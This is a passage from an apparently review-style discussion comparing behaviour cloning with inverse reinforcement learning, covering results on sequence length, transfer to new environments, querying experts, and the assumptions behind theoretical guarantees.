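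They suggest that longer strings require a more complicated policy, so the list of candidates effectively grows. To check this, they multiplied the sizes of the expert network's weight matrices, a rough measure of complexity, and found that the product also grew with length. On a simple car-racing task, both the loss and this measure grew much less. These results fit the explanation but don't establish it, because they come from only two tasks and an indirect measure.

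Brackets look like a good case for learning a reward, because one short rule determines whether a string of any length is valid. A learner that inferred the rule could practise on longer strings without new examples. Foster and colleagues didn't test this, and ordinary writing has no such simple rule. Human writers also vary, so the guarantee for deterministic experts doesn't cover supervised fine-tuning on their answers, though the weaker one for random experts does if the network can represent how they write.

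### Where the results agree and where they clash

The experiments consistently show that a good clone is hard to beat when demonstrations are plentiful and the environment doesn't change. They also show that IRL can work with fewer demonstrations if the reward is much simpler than the policy and the learner has an accurate model or can practise. The 2004 gridworld meets these conditions, as do Piot and colleagues' experiments with sparse and state-only rewards.

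The evidence on transfer is less consistent. In Villin and colleagues' tests, IRL with demonstrations from one environment did worse in new environments than a cloned policy, whereas Piot and colleagues' IRL methods beat even a perfect copy. The true reward probably explains much of the difference, since Villin and colleagues' unrestricted reward most resembles the case in which Piot and colleagues also found cloning better. Villin and colleagues also reported the largest loss over 1,000 new environments, while Piot and colleagues reported an average. A learned reward that usually transfers well but occasionally fails badly would score well on average loss and poorly on maximum loss.

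The disagreement over whether asking the expert questions helps comes mainly from different assumptions. Ross and Bagnell's algorithms and DAgger can help a learner that makes mistakes the expert would know how to correct. Rajaraman and colleagues, and later Foster and colleagues, showed that asking doesn't help in the worst case, where the learner may never reach the situation it should have asked about. Neither result rules out a benefit on ordinary tasks. Foster and colleagues expect one in practice and suspect that current theory is too coarse to capture it.

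The strongest guarantees on both sides also leave out most human experts. Cloning's linear bound and MIMIC-MD's improvement both assume an expert who always takes the same action in a given state, while maximum-entropy IRL assumes an expert whose actions vary. None of the experiments gave a strong neural clone and an IRL method the same varied human demonstrations, trained both under the same disturbances, and then changed the dynamics. Such a test would separate the benefit of the learned reward from the benefits of the model and of training under disturbances.
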